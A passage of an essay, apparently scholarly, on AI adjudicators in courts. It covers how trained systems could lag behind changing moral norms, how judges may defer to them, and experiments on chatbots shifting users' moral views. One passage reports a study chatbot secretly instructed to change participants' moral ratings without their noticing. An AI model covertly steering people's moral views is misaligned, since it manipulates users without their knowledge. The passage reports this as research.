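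Paar (2026) argues that AI systems fundamentally lack the understanding of society that judging requires. This is hard to defend for language models, which are trained on more news than any judge has read. A stronger objection is that their training data ends on a particular date, and that their developers decide how it should influence them.

Re and Solow-Niederman also use "value updating" more broadly than defined above, to include changes in values that technology itself causes. They contrast equitable justice, which relies on discretion and mercy in the individual case, with codified justice, which applies standard rules to measurable facts. Machines make codified justice cheap to deliver, so people may come to expect it. For example, some murder laws require that the killer had a "malignant heart". If a machine handled everything else about a murder case well, that moral requirement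 might start to seem inefficient, and legislators could remove it. The law's values would still be changing, but toward what machines can handle. An article on the legal review site Jotwell describes a similar risk in soccer, where video review may lead referees to ask only whether a tackle broke a rule, rather than whether it deserves a penalty.

Technology companies replace their models much faster than governments replace judges, so a court that always used the latest model would have a new judge every few months. But its values would depend on the company's training choices, which need not follow public opinion or the experience of the people who come to court. In Posner and Saran's tests, successive models became stricter formalists without any public vote for that change.

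### Reviewers who defer

Crootof gives several reasons to doubt that human judges would correct the system as their own values change, even if they reviewed every draft. Judges may trust the system too much, lose skills they no longer practise, or expect more criticism for rejecting a recommendation than for accepting it.

Crootof also points out that designers usually intend human intervention for exceptional cases, but when norms change, unfair results become common. A judge might, for example, reject 2 of every 100 drafts because the cases are unusual. If norms shift so that 30 in 100 seem unjust, the judge would have to reject 15 times as many, and a court administrator who saw the figures might conclude that the judge was at fault.

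The evidence on whether judges defer to such tools is mixed. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that this changed how judges set bail but led to only a small increase in releases, and that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Federal judges moved away from the US sentencing guidelines after the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. The share of sentences within the recommended range fell from about 70% to less than half by 2014, partly because prosecutors often asked for lower sentences. Judges in both groups had worked without the tool before, or had colleagues who had. Judges may behave differently if they have only ever worked from drafts, or if they are given a finished opinion instead of a number.

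### How far behind a system could fall

Deference matters more when a system learns from rulings it helped to write. The following model is purely illustrative, with invented figures. Suppose the prison term that the public thinks right for some offence falls by one month every year. An AI adjudicator imposes the average sentence in its training data, and engineers retrain it continually on rulings that are *L* years old on average. A share *f* of those rulings are the system's own, including drafts that judges signed unchanged. The rest come from judges who follow the public norms of the day. Let *D* be the number of years by which the system is behind the public, once that number has settled down. Then

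*D* = (1 − *f*) × *L* + *f* × (*L* + *D*).

The first part covers the judges' rulings, which were up to date when they were made and are now *L* years old. The second covers the system's own rulings, which were already *D* years out of date when it made them and have aged another *L* years since. Solving for *D* gives

*D* = *L* / (1 − *f*).

With *L* = 10, a system that learns only from judges (*f* = 0) is 10 years behind, so its sentences are 10 months too long by current standards. If half the training data are its own rulings (*f* = 0.5), the lag is 20 years, and if three quarters are (*f* = 0.75), it is 40 years. As *f* approaches 1, the lag grows without limit.

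The model assumes that norms move steadily in one direction, that *f* stays constant, and that the system's rulings and the judges' rulings have the same average age. It also assumes that the system learns only from these rulings and that its own rulings don't affect what the public thinks. If norms changed once and then stayed put, the system would gradually catch up as long as *f* was below 1. The lag would be much shorter for a language model that read new statutes and current news. A long lag could be good if the public had become harsher in a panic.

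If judges are themselves *H* years behind the public, a system that learns from them is *H* + *L*/(1 − *f*) years behind, so their lag adds to the system's. Under this formula, excluding the system's own rulings from its training data would shorten the lag. That is simple when the system decides alone, but much harder when judges sign its drafts, because the court's records may not show whether the judge or the system did the reasoning.

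### Evidence from benefits and sentencing

No court has used an AI adjudicator long enough to show whether it slows moral change. The closest evidence comes from public agencies and from the older forms of codified justice that Re and Solow-Niederman mention, such as sentencing guidelines and tables for disability benefits.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. The law based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme often averaged annual income from tax records over the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight even while out of work and properly claiming benefits. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that this averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal,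 rulings at that level of the tribunal were not public, and the scheme kept using the method until late 2019.

Robodebt shows that people can win case after case without changing the system that produced the decisions. It is weaker evidence about moral change, because the averaging was legally unsound from the beginning. Hildebrandt mentions similar cases that were also mistakes by the standards of their time. In Sweden, a faulty algorithm stopped payments to as many as 70,000 unemployed people, and in the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud.

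The American disability system is a better example of rules becoming outdated. Adjudicators refuse benefits to people who could still do some job that exists in significant numbers, and for decades they looked for such jobs in a government directory last revised in 1991. The Social Security Administration didn't tell them to stop relying on more than 100 of its occupations until 2024. Human adjudicators made these decisions throughout, and many must have known that those jobs had almost disappeared.

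Sentences for cocaine are the clearest case involving a moral norm. In 1986 Congress set the same five-year minimum for 5 grams of crack as for 500 grams of powder, and the Sentencing Commission built this 100-to-1 ratio into the table in its guidelines. Most people convicted of crack offences were Black, and many people came to think the ratio unjust. The Commission proposed equal treatment in 1995, but Congress rejected the proposal and only reduced the ratio in 2010, to 18 to 1. The delay was mainly political, so it can't be blamed entirely on a table, whether on paper or in software. But the table did stop judges from acting on this view in the meantime, as many would have done when they still had wide discretion.

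### Human law also freezes

Even without machines, judges have preserved some strange rules. Deakin borrows the term "frozen accident" from biology for a feature that made sense in an earlier environment but has survived into one where it no longer does.

From the 1830s, English courts held that a worker hurt by a colleague's carelessness could not sue their employer, because the worker had supposedly agreed to run that risk. Late in the century, the courts got round this defence by letting workers sue employers who had broken a safety statute. Parliament abolished the defence in 1948, so the workaround was no longer needed, but by then it was too late to merge the claim back into the ordinary law of negligence. Breach of statutory duty remains a separate wrong with notoriously unclear rules, even though Parliament took most workplace safety claims out of it in 2013.

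A distinction carried over from older law also left many workers without protection. In the nineteenth century, "servants", who were mostly manual workers, could go to prison for breaking a contract of service, while clerks and managers could not. Early laws on workplace injuries and social insurance reused this distinction for a different purpose, and courts used it to exclude many professional and managerial workers. The National Insurance Act of 1946 brought all employees into one scheme. Deakin, in *Judging in the Common Law Tradition*, describes a general tendency among modern British judges to avoid reasoning from a statute's purpose when they interpret legal concepts such as employment.

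So human law is a low standard for an AI adjudicator to meet. Deakin describes long periods of little change interrupted by rapid innovation, often set off by legislation, and software might follow much the same pattern. But with software, we could lose the ability to work around a rule. The separate claim is an oddity today because lawyers and judges once used it to help injured workers whom the main rule excluded, decades before Parliament acted. An adjudicator programmed to reject every claim over a colleague's carelessness would have rejected them all until 1948, unless its programmers had happened to include the separate claim.

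People can also agree not to use a bad rule. In 1957 the House of Lords let an employer, in practice its insurer, recover compensation from the employee who had caused an accident. The ruling threatened the arrangement under which businesses, not their workers, pay for accidents at work. Insurers responded with a "gentlemen's agreement" not to bring such claims. If software had billed employees automatically, it would have needed a formal change to stop the claims.

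### Updating every court at once

An encoded rule can change faster than a human practice once someone decides to change it. After a supreme court overrules a precedent, lawyers have to find the new ruling, and reluctant judges may interpret it narrowly for years. An update to a shared program could reach every courtroom overnight. Courts can stop a system just as suddenly. In February 2020 a Dutch court ended the use of SyRI, a program for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life.

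The same speed spreads mistakes, and Crootof warns that a system used everywhere will repeat its errors everywhere. A shared system also stops states from trying different rules. Georgia could accept the right to privacy while New York refused it, and courts elsewhere could see how Georgia's rule worked before they chose. If all the states had used one adjudicator in 1902, the only choice would have been whether to update it for the whole country. When courts decide separately, people with a new claim can start by persuading one of them, but under a shared system they have to persuade whoever controls the software.

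Legislatures can still act. New York's passed a privacy law in 1903, a year after the flour case, but it was spurred on by newspaper outrage and sympathy for the young woman involved. People convicted of crack offences waited 24 years for legislators to act. Old software can also limit what a legislature can do. In March 2020, when the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work, lawmakers wanted to replace their lost wages. Many states ran unemployment benefits on decades-old programs that could not easily calculate a different supplement for each person, so Congress gave everyone the same extra $600 a week. Many low-paid workers received more than their lost wages, while better-paid workers still received much less.

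## How machine judgments could affect people's moral views

Public outrage, like that over the flour case, could force a government to replace outdated software, as long as people still became angry. Some philosophers worry that people might not become angry, because machines that make moral judgments could shape what people think is right.

### The argument that machines would preserve current norms

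Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that "moral machines" are likely to slow moral progress. By this they mean machines that compute with representations of human values in order to act or give advice. A fire alarm is not a moral machine, although people approve of what it does, because nothing inside it represents a value. A self-driving car that must choose between hitting three adults and hitting two children is one, and so is an AI adjudicator that weighs a tenant's hardship against her landlord's contract. The argument has three premises:

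1. Builders encode prevailing norms, because users trust machines that agree with them.
2. People hand moral decisions over to these machines.
3. People who do this are less exposed to reformers, who have brought about most moral progress.

Builders can't avoid the problem by encoding only values that everyone accepts. Human rights, for example, don't determine whether a car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian. Kenward and Sinclair expect builders to fill such gaps with their users' values, since people prefer machines whose moral judgments match theirs and trust a system more each time it does what they expect. Liu and Moore found some support for this when they tested reactions to an AI system's verdicts on contentious political and moral issues. People were more willing to act on a verdict that agreed with their existing beliefs.

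This premise fits courts less well than consumer products. Litigants don't choose a court's software, so its builders have to please judges and officials, and the system must also follow the law. Some builders, such as Anthropic with Constitutional AI, write their own moral principles instead of copying their users' values.

The second premise has more familiar examples. Some non-religious Jews ask a rabbi to decide a medical dilemma for them, and over-reliance on autopilots has caused accidents. Kenward and Sinclair add that a machine can give people an excuse for not living up to their values. People tend to profess more progressive values than they act on, and they find the mismatch uncomfortable. A landlord who believes in compassion but wants to evict a tenant could consult a system that reflects ordinary practice, be told that eviction is acceptable, and stop feeling guilty.

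The third premise is that moral progress happens when reformers, who start as a minority, win over the majority by argument, example and self-sacrifice. If a machine makes a decision for people, they have less reason to listen to a campaigner who wants them to decide differently. Kenward and Sinclair also expect machine morality to produce "frozen accidents" like those Deakin found in employment law.

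The argument that machine judgments would hold back moral progress relies on the claim that people will sometimes follow a machine when they might otherwise have followed a reformer. But the same people might otherwise have followed a demagogue. If a machine with average opinions stops 10 people from listening to a campaigner against torture and 20 from listening to a campaigner for it, the machine has done some good. Every great reform began as a minority view, but so did many terrible ideas, so the argument also needs to show that the views people would stop hearing are better on the whole than average opinion.

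### The Minimal Principle of Moral Progress

Kenward and Sinclair need some standard of progress, but a complete one would defeat their argument because builders could encode it. They instead offer a partial standard, the Minimal Principle of Moral Progress. A change in a community's values is progress by this standard if it alters people's behaviour in a way that makes catastrophic, large-scale suffering substantially less likely, without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. Their main example is a society that comes to regard heavy pollution as wrong and pollutes much less as a result.

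Any change that meets the principle is progress, but a change can be progress without meeting it. The 1991 ruling on marital rape, for example, was progress even though it did not make a catastrophe less likely.

The principle draws on both welfare and rights. It aims to prevent mass suffering, but a government could not satisfy it by, for example, forcibly sterilising large numbers of people to reduce pollution. The word "corresponding" leaves open how many rights violations would be too many, so the principle could not serve as an instruction to an adjudicator. It also gives little guidance on most of what courts do, since evictions and divorces rarely affect the risk of catastrophe. Anyone who fears that AI adjudicators will slow progress in these areas needs a fuller standard.

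### Why not encode better values?

If prevailing norms are inadequate, builders could give machines more progressive ones. Kenward and Sinclair doubt that this would be legitimate. Many sets of values would satisfy their principle, so an engineer who picked one would be imposing a personal outlook on everyone. An engineer who tries to reflect prevailing norms, by contrast, can claim some democratic authority. This is a good objection to a software company choosing a court's values, but a weaker one when the values come from a constitution. In 1995 South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty even though it assumed that most South Africans wanted to keep it.

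Kenward and Sinclair also expect people to reject such machines. People tend to belittle those whose good conduct makes their own look bad, which psychologists call "do-gooder derogation". The tendency is strongest when people want to do what is being criticised, or when the critic seems to claim the moral high ground or to be a hypocrite. A machine that advises people not to fly may provoke this reaction because it has never had to give up a holiday itself. People also discount the opinions of outsiders, sometimes so strongly that hearing an outsider's argument hardens their own position, and Kenward and Sinclair call machines "in some sense the ultimate outgroup". They mention the 2020 protests in Britain over an algorithm that set school-leavers' grades, but those students mainly thought the grades were unfair, and they could have thought the same of grades set by a human.

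People who resent moral advice from machines this much seem unlikely to hand moral decisions over to them. Kenward and Sinclair could reply that people accept agreeable machines and reject demanding ones, which fits Liu and Moore's result. But they also claim that machines can use only the least effective methods of persuasion, such as giving sensible reasons. They admitted in 2021 that they had little direct evidence, because few machines were making moral decisions, and experiments with language models have since cast doubt on their claim about persuasion.

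### Experiments on moral advice

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, and the other argued for whatever would bring the greatest overall benefit. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more.

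In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act did more good than harm, so the two theories conflicted. In the other half it did not, so both theories rejected the act. This lets researchers measure two separate inclinations. If *A* is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the theories agree, and *C* is the share they reject when the theories conflict, then

*U* = *A* − *C* and *D* = *C* / (1 − *U*)

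where *U* is the person's utilitarian inclination and *D* their deontological one. Someone who rejects 9 out of 10 acts when the theories agree and 6 out of 10 when they conflict has *U* = 0.3 and *D* = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other about the same. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. The effect outlasted the conversations, with differences of 0.53 and 0.73 two weeks later, though some people may have remembered their earlier answers because the dilemmas were the same.

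A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether these changes affected political opinions. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's deontological inclinations, which lowered their intention to vote for all 11 new policies, including abortion freedom, gun restrictions, compulsory organ donation and harsher interrogation of terrorists. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind. Lyu and colleagues explain that people who focus on not doing wrong see approving a new policy as a risky act and keeping the old one as doing nothing. If so, a rights-based machine could make its users more cautious about legal change in any political direction.

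The choice of policies may explain the result more simply, though. Most of the 11 policies would either let the state coerce people or legalise something that many consider wrong. People who rejected a proposal to introduce conscription might have supported one to end it. The evidence is also less direct than in the first experiment, because Lyu and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random but had to estimate statistically how much of the effect came from moral inclinations.

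In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral each act was on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. The table shows average ratings for the 26 people who heard arguments for both leniency and strictness and returned two weeks later.

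| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| None | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people give them a second time, which is also the direction in which the chatbot always pushed. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this tendency as the explanation for the change in ratings. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they did not notice the persuasion. Their views about punishment changed much less consistently, so a machine that changes people's opinion of a crime may not change the sentence they want.

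Even brief reasons seem to matter. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested 165 people in Russia on dilemmas similar to the runaway mine train. Some participants heard a group of actors on a video call agree on an unpopular answer. Others heard the answer from a robotic voice that they believed was an AI, either with no justification or with a sentence or two of it. The researchers conclude that the AI with reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and more than the AI without reasons. But their measure of conformity is confusing, because it treats closeness to the control group's usual answers as conformity, even though the AI was supposed to contradict those answers.

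An AI can also influence people by telling them what their moral views are. In Chan, Doyle and colleagues' *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, participants answered 14 questions and received a random assessment of their moral views that supposedly came from an AI. Those told they would care more about life expectancy then gave it more weight when choosing who should receive a kidney.

These experiments undermine Kenward and Sinclair's claim that machines are poor persuaders, but they support the more basic claim that machines can influence moral views. They are less directly relevant to courts, because an adjudicator does not hold long conversations with the public, and most people hear about rulings from the news, if at all. Judges who work with a drafting system every day are most like the participants. Value updating relies on judges learning from the world around them, but these judges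 might learn some of their values from the system.

### Would people's views converge?

None of these experiments measured whether people's moral views became more alike. An average shift doesn't show this, because if everyone's rating rises by one point, they disagree as much as before. Views converge if people move part of the way towards the same machine. Suppose a person's rating is *x*, the machine's is *m*, and the person moves a fraction *k* of the distance between them. The new rating is

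*x* + *k*(*m* − *x*).

If two people each move a fraction *k* of the way toward the same machine's rating, the gap between them shrinks by that fraction. For example, if *k* is 0.25 and the machine's rating is 7, someone at 3 moves to 4 and someone at 7 stays there, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3. But if the two people use machines that give different judgments, they can move apart, as Lyu and colleagues' two groups did. Commercial models give very different advice on matters such as breaking a contract, so competition between them may preserve some disagreement, which a single adjudicator used by every court in a country would not do.

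The experiments did not test Kenward and Sinclair's third premise either. Researchers could test it by showing some participants an AI's verdict on a disputed issue, having a human campaigner argue the other side to everyone, and checking whether those who saw the verdict changed their minds less than those who didn't. Until then, the claim that machine verdicts make people less receptive to reformers' arguments is a conjecture. The verdicts could also have the opposite effect, since someone who disagrees with one may become more interested in the issue.

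### Meeting the person being judged

Courts may affect people's moral views through what they let people see as well as what they decide. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, van Grunsven (2026) uses "moral perception" to mean seeing one another as people whose experiences matter. It is usually effortless, as when a parent feels a child shivering and wraps the child up without stopping to reason. But it often fails, especially with people unlike the observer. For example, many people have misread autistic people's movements and expressions as meaningless. Moral perceptual progress is the slow work of learning to see such people properly. Van Grunsven takes the idea from the philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought this work never ends.

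Van Grunsven argues that modern law helps people recognise each other's moral standing. The rule of law developed partly as a rejection of torture, and so recognised that even a prisoner's body belongs to someone with moral standing. People also learn from statutes whose lives matter. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 influenced those views for the better, and the Nuremberg Laws for the worse. Finally, a hearing lets a judge meet the particular person affected. In the eviction case, a judge who has read only that the tenant missed three payments may see her differently after hearing how she lost her job.

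AI adjudication could lead to fewer hearings, and the software may leave out whatever it can't quantify. Law schools may spend more time teaching students to use the software and less time teaching them to pay attention to people. People whom the law has overlooked may stop demanding recognition if they expect the system to repeat its past decisions. In 1990, disabled activists left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the US Capitol to demand a law against discrimination. Van Grunsven asks what change such people could reasonably expect from an automated legal system.

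Van Grunsven admits that human perception is biased too. The Americans with Disabilities Act required employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, but employers won 92% of the court cases in the following ten years. For her, this shows how judges can undo progress made through legislation. The figure is hard to interpret, though, because employers often settle the strongest claims out of court, and because the Supreme Court defined disability narrowly until Congress changed the law in 2008. Many of the cases also ended on written motions before a trial, so they are weak evidence of what happens when judges and workers meet.

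Van Grunsven's argument needs evidence that judges see people more accurately when they meet them. Meeting may help, but a hearing also reveals a person's skin colour and accent, which can trigger prejudice. Her point about quantification is strongest against risk scores like COMPAS. A language model can read the tenant's account of her life, although van Grunsven would reply that the model cannot be moved by it. Some AI systems don't replace a meeting, such as the arbitrator that decides construction disputes from documents. Van Grunsven's worry is most serious where software replaces hearings about someone's liberty, home or children.

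Van Grunsven tentatively suggests some helpful uses. Software could challenge a judge's thinking and flag the kinds of decision in which judges have often failed to see people properly. Designers could seek out critics of a system, including people it will affect, at every stage of its development. Language models could also help judges explore different interpretations of a case. Technology has improved moral perception before. Devices that help non-speaking autistic people communicate have led others to recognise them as people with rich inner lives.

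### Whether people respect a machine's ruling

A court can influence people's morals only if they care what it decides. Avery (2025), in *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority*, argues that law has a moral "halo", a term from the legal scholar Donald Regan. People feel they ought to respect the law, they let it influence their own moral beliefs, and they treat it as a sign of what others believe.

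The last of these effects has the best evidence. After the US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage in 2015, the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck found that people thought public support had grown but had not changed their own attitudes. Avery also cites the 1967 ruling that struck down bans on interracial marriage, but most Americans did not approve of such marriages until the 1990s, so it is hard to say how much of the change in attitudes the ruling caused.

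In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) tested how a court's use of AI affects the moral influence of its opinions. Participants read about a court interpreting a law on the use of a public park. The judges either worked alone, used AI for research, or merely approved an opinion that AI had researched and drafted. The opinion was identical each time. When AI had drafted it, participants gave it less moral authority, thought it less able to shape moral beliefs, and saw it as less connected to social norms. Using AI only for research had a similar but smaller effect. Avery found the same pattern for statutes.

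Other experiments suggest that people are easier to reassure about fairness. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people generally see human judges as fairer than machines, but not in all circumstances. For *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The overall fairness gap disappeared when a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal. This is consistent with Avery, because people can think a procedure fair without looking to its results for moral guidance. But it also means that a court could make an automated process look fair by adding a reviewer who does almost nothing.

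Avery's results weaken Kenward and Sinclair's argument as it applies to courts. If people respect machine-made rulings less, those rulings will do less to entrench old norms, but also less to spread new ones. If AI had drafted the 1991 ruling on marital rape, fewer husbands might have taken it as a sign that society's views had changed. This loss of influence occurs only when people know a court used AI, and it may fade as they get used to the practice.

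### How AI could speed moral change

Kenward and Sinclair concede that progressive machines might sometimes help. One way would be to expose inconsistencies, as reformers have often done to change people's minds. Suppose a program reads every eviction ruling in a city and finds that judges grant repayment plans to 60% of tenants with lawyers but only 30% of similar tenants without them. No judge could see this from a single courtroom. The finding would embarrass the court, but it wouldn't determine the remedy, because judges could also become consistent by refusing plans to everyone.

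A system could also challenge judges directly. In *Taking Turing by surprise*, Delacroix (2018) fears that people who rarely have to make moral judgments will lose the ability to question their own practices, so she wants decision-support systems to occasionally jolt users out of their moral habits. A court's system might show a judge the best argument against the ruling they were about to make. It would have to do this sparingly, because people soon learn to dismiss a warning that appears every time.

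Delacroix is more doubtful about machines that revise their own morals. In people, moral change often begins when a surprise disturbs a deep habit, and breaking the habit takes effort. Machines have no such habits, so she expects their moral views to develop differently from ours, and we might eventually stop understanding them. On this view, an AI judge that revised its own morals could be as troubling as one that never changed.

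AI could also give more people access to moral and legal arguments. The woman on the flour posters needed a lawyer to argue for a new right. A language model could now help almost anyone draft such an argument, so courts might hear new kinds of claims sooner. AI can also weaken settled beliefs. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which personalised conversations with GPT-4 lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

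But Teng and colleagues' own chatbot made people stricter or more lenient depending on its instructions, and opponents of reform can use the same tools. Wider access to arguments would therefore speed moral progress only if better arguments usually win. Suttle and Lillis's experiment is only weak evidence that they do. Better legal material usually gave advocates an advantage, but it was small, and the judges were language models rather than people.

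## Keeping an encoded moral theory open to revision

A better argument can change a court's rulings only if the judge, human or software, can respond to it. Whether software can respond depends partly on what its designers encoded. They can encode a norm that most people accept at the time, such as "sex between men is a crime". They can also encode a theory, such as "punish only conduct that leaves people worse off", and let the system work out the norms from the facts. An encoded norm goes out of date when opinion changes, whereas a system that applies a theory might reach the new answer before the public does. But somebody has to fill in the theory's details before the system can use it to decide cases, and designers may fill them in with the prejudices of their day.

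### What stays fixed and what can move

A welfare-based adjudicator has a fixed instruction to choose the ruling with the best effects on welfare. Designers can change how it measures welfare and whose welfare counts, for example by adding foreigners, future people or animals. They can also change which preferences it includes. Dworkin separated personal preferences, which concern a person's own life, from external preferences, which concern how other people should live or be treated. Wanting a flat is a personal preference, and wanting immigrants not to get flats is an external one. A system can count both kinds or only personal preferences.

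A rights-based adjudicator always lets some claims override gains in total welfare, but its designers can change the list of rights, who holds them and how abstractly the system states each one. How abstractly a right is stated can alone decide a case. In 1986, the US Supreme Court asked whether the Constitution gave gay people a right to engage in sodomy, and it let states punish gay sex. It reversed itself in 2003 after asking whether the liberty of adults covers their private, consensual relationships.

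### Three reforms

Suppose that courts with the power to strike down laws had installed an AI adjudicator shortly before each of three reforms.

England hanged men for sodomy until 1835. Around 1785, Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, but it was not published in full until 1978. He examined the harms people blamed on it, such as weakening men, shrinking the population and depriving women of husbands, and found no good evidence for any of them. He didn't think public hostility was a reason to punish. Kant condemned such acts in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) as a wrong against humanity in one's own person, and proposed castration as the penalty for "pederasty", a word that then commonly covered sex between men.

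The welfare theory seems to do much better here only because Bentham left out other people's disapproval. Suppose 50,000 men each lost 40 units of welfare under the ban, through fear, blackmail and punishment, for a total loss of 2 million units. If 5 million other people each gained half a unit from living in a country that banned what disgusted them, the gain would be 2.5 million units and the ban would stand. A system that ignored external preferences would strike the ban down.

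Kant's theory did not require his verdict. His general principle of right permits any action compatible with everyone else's freedom under a universal law, and private sex between consenting adults seems to meet that test. An adjudicator applying the principle could have struck down the ban, while one given Kant's own list of wrongs would have enforced it.

Dworkin developed his distinction between kinds of preferences partly to explain what was wrong with racial segregation. In 1946 the University of Texas refused to admit Heman Sweatt to its law school because he was Black. If most Texans wanted segregated universities, a system that counted this preference might have ruled for the university. Dworkin objected that such a system would make Sweatt's chances depend on how much other people respected him, so it would not really treat everyone's welfare equally.

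External preferences are hard to leave out. A white student might say only that they would enjoy law school more with white classmates, which looks like a preference about their own life. Dworkin thought that preferences like this often depend on prejudice and that no practical procedure could filter them out. He concluded that people need rights to protect them from calculations that count such preferences.

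In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the lower courts had found that the Black and white schools were equal, or becoming equal, in their buildings, curricula and teachers' pay. A rights-based system would therefore have upheld segregation if it defined equality as equal facilities, but struck it down if it defined equality as equal standing among citizens. A welfare-based system might have detected no harm if it measured only spending and exam results. The Supreme Court cited psychological research suggesting that segregation made Black children feel inferior. A system that measured this would have detected serious harm, but the children's case would then have depended on research that critics soon attacked.

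Resistance to the ruling also reduced welfare. In 1958 the school board in Little Rock, Arkansas, asked to postpone desegregation for two and a half years because of violent opposition. The Supreme Court refused, holding that the children's rights could not give way to violence. A welfare-based system could also have refused, on the ground that granting the delay would encourage more violence, but it would have had to predict that effect.

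For animals, the important choice in encoding a moral theory is which beings count morally. Bentham argued in 1789 that this depends on whether a creature can suffer, not on whether it can reason or talk. Kant held that we have duties only to rational beings, though he opposed cruelty to animals because it makes people callous towards one another. In 1822 the British Parliament made it a crime to treat cattle and horses cruelly. A welfare-based court that counted only humans would have weighed a drover's convenience against the distress of passers-by and ignored the suffering of the ox. A Kantian court could have upheld the law to protect people, but it could never have recognised a claim belonging to the ox itself.

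Rights theories can also include animals. The philosopher Tom Regan argued in 1983 that any animal whose life can go well or badly from its own point of view has rights. Courts have mostly disagreed. In 2022 New York's highest court refused, five to two, to consider releasing an elephant named Happy from the Bronx Zoo, because the procedure her lawyers used protects only humans.

| Reform | Welfare version that resists | Welfare version that helps | Rights version that resists | Rights version that helps |
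|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal same-sex relations | Counts disapproval | Counts only effects on people's own lives | Contains Kant's list of wrongs | Protects equal freedom |
| End of segregation | Measures spending and exam results | Measures humiliation too | Requires equal facilities | Requires equal standing |
| Protection of animals | Counts only humans | Counts whatever can suffer | Gives rights only to rational beings | Gives rights to any animal with a life of its own |

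In hindsight, it is easy to pick the version of a moral theory that would have helped. A designer in 1785 would probably have counted public disgust, and one in 1820 would have had a strong motive to leave out animals, because counting their suffering fully could have closed the slaughterhouses. Stating principles abstractly gives later users more room but also leaves more to the system that interprets them. A language model trained on the books of 1785 might interpret "equal freedom" as most people did then.

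Researchers could now test something like this. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes several language models trained from scratch on old text. One of the largest, Talkie, learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1930, including court rulings. An experimenter could give Talkie different versions of each theory and ask it to decide a segregation case. Its answers would show whether the wording of a principle can lead a model away from the opinions in its training data, though, as Yakura and colleagues point out, they would not establish what people in 1930 believed. A modern model told to act as if it were 1930 would be a poor substitute, because such instructions don't reliably remove its later knowledge.

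### Designs that force a second look

If designers can't be trusted to choose the right version the first time, the court needs some way to make them reconsider, such as replacing the system on a fixed schedule. According to Crootof, Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) proposes replacing AI judges every three years to keep up with changing attitudes about legal values. Crootof thinks courts would need legally enforced updates and planned obsolescence, with a separate budget for them, because an agency short of money will otherwise keep the old version running.

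A new system is only as current as its training data and instructions. A replacement trained on the same old rulings would be new software with the same values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, offer a way to think about how fast updates need to be. Their mathematical model, developed at Google DeepMind, concerns personal assistants. Each assistant learns its user's values and also pulls the user towards the values it has learned, which are slightly out of date. Meanwhile, the values that best suit people's circumstances keep moving. In the long run, the user is behind by

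(*v* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*)

where *v* is how fast the best-suited values move, *w* is how fast people learn from experience, *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls on its user and *λ* is how fast it updates its picture of them. If *α* and *λ* are equal, as they are in the model's default settings, the assistant doubles the user's lag. If it updates at a fifth of that speed, the lag is six times what it would be without an assistant. Updating five times faster instead leaves the lag only 20% longer. The speed of updating therefore matters most where people rely on the system heavily, but very rapid updates could make values swing back and forth.

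Tomašev and colleagues also simulated assistants that reduce their influence after a sudden change. Unless such an assistant also updates faster, its old picture pulls users back after they have adapted. A court that suspended its system during a controversy and later switched the same version back on would run a similar risk.

An expiry date is stricter than a replacement schedule because the rule stops working unless somebody renews it. This forces lawmakers to revisit the rule, but they can still renew it without updating it. The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 temporarily required certain states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their election rules, and Congress had to reconsider the requirement several times. But when Congress renewed it in 2006 for another 25 years, it kept a formula that selected places by their conduct in the 1960s and early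 1970s. The Supreme Court struck down the formula in 2013 because it was out of date. A court with a backlog would be similarly tempted to renew its software without examining it closely, because otherwise it would have to find enough judges to take over the cases.

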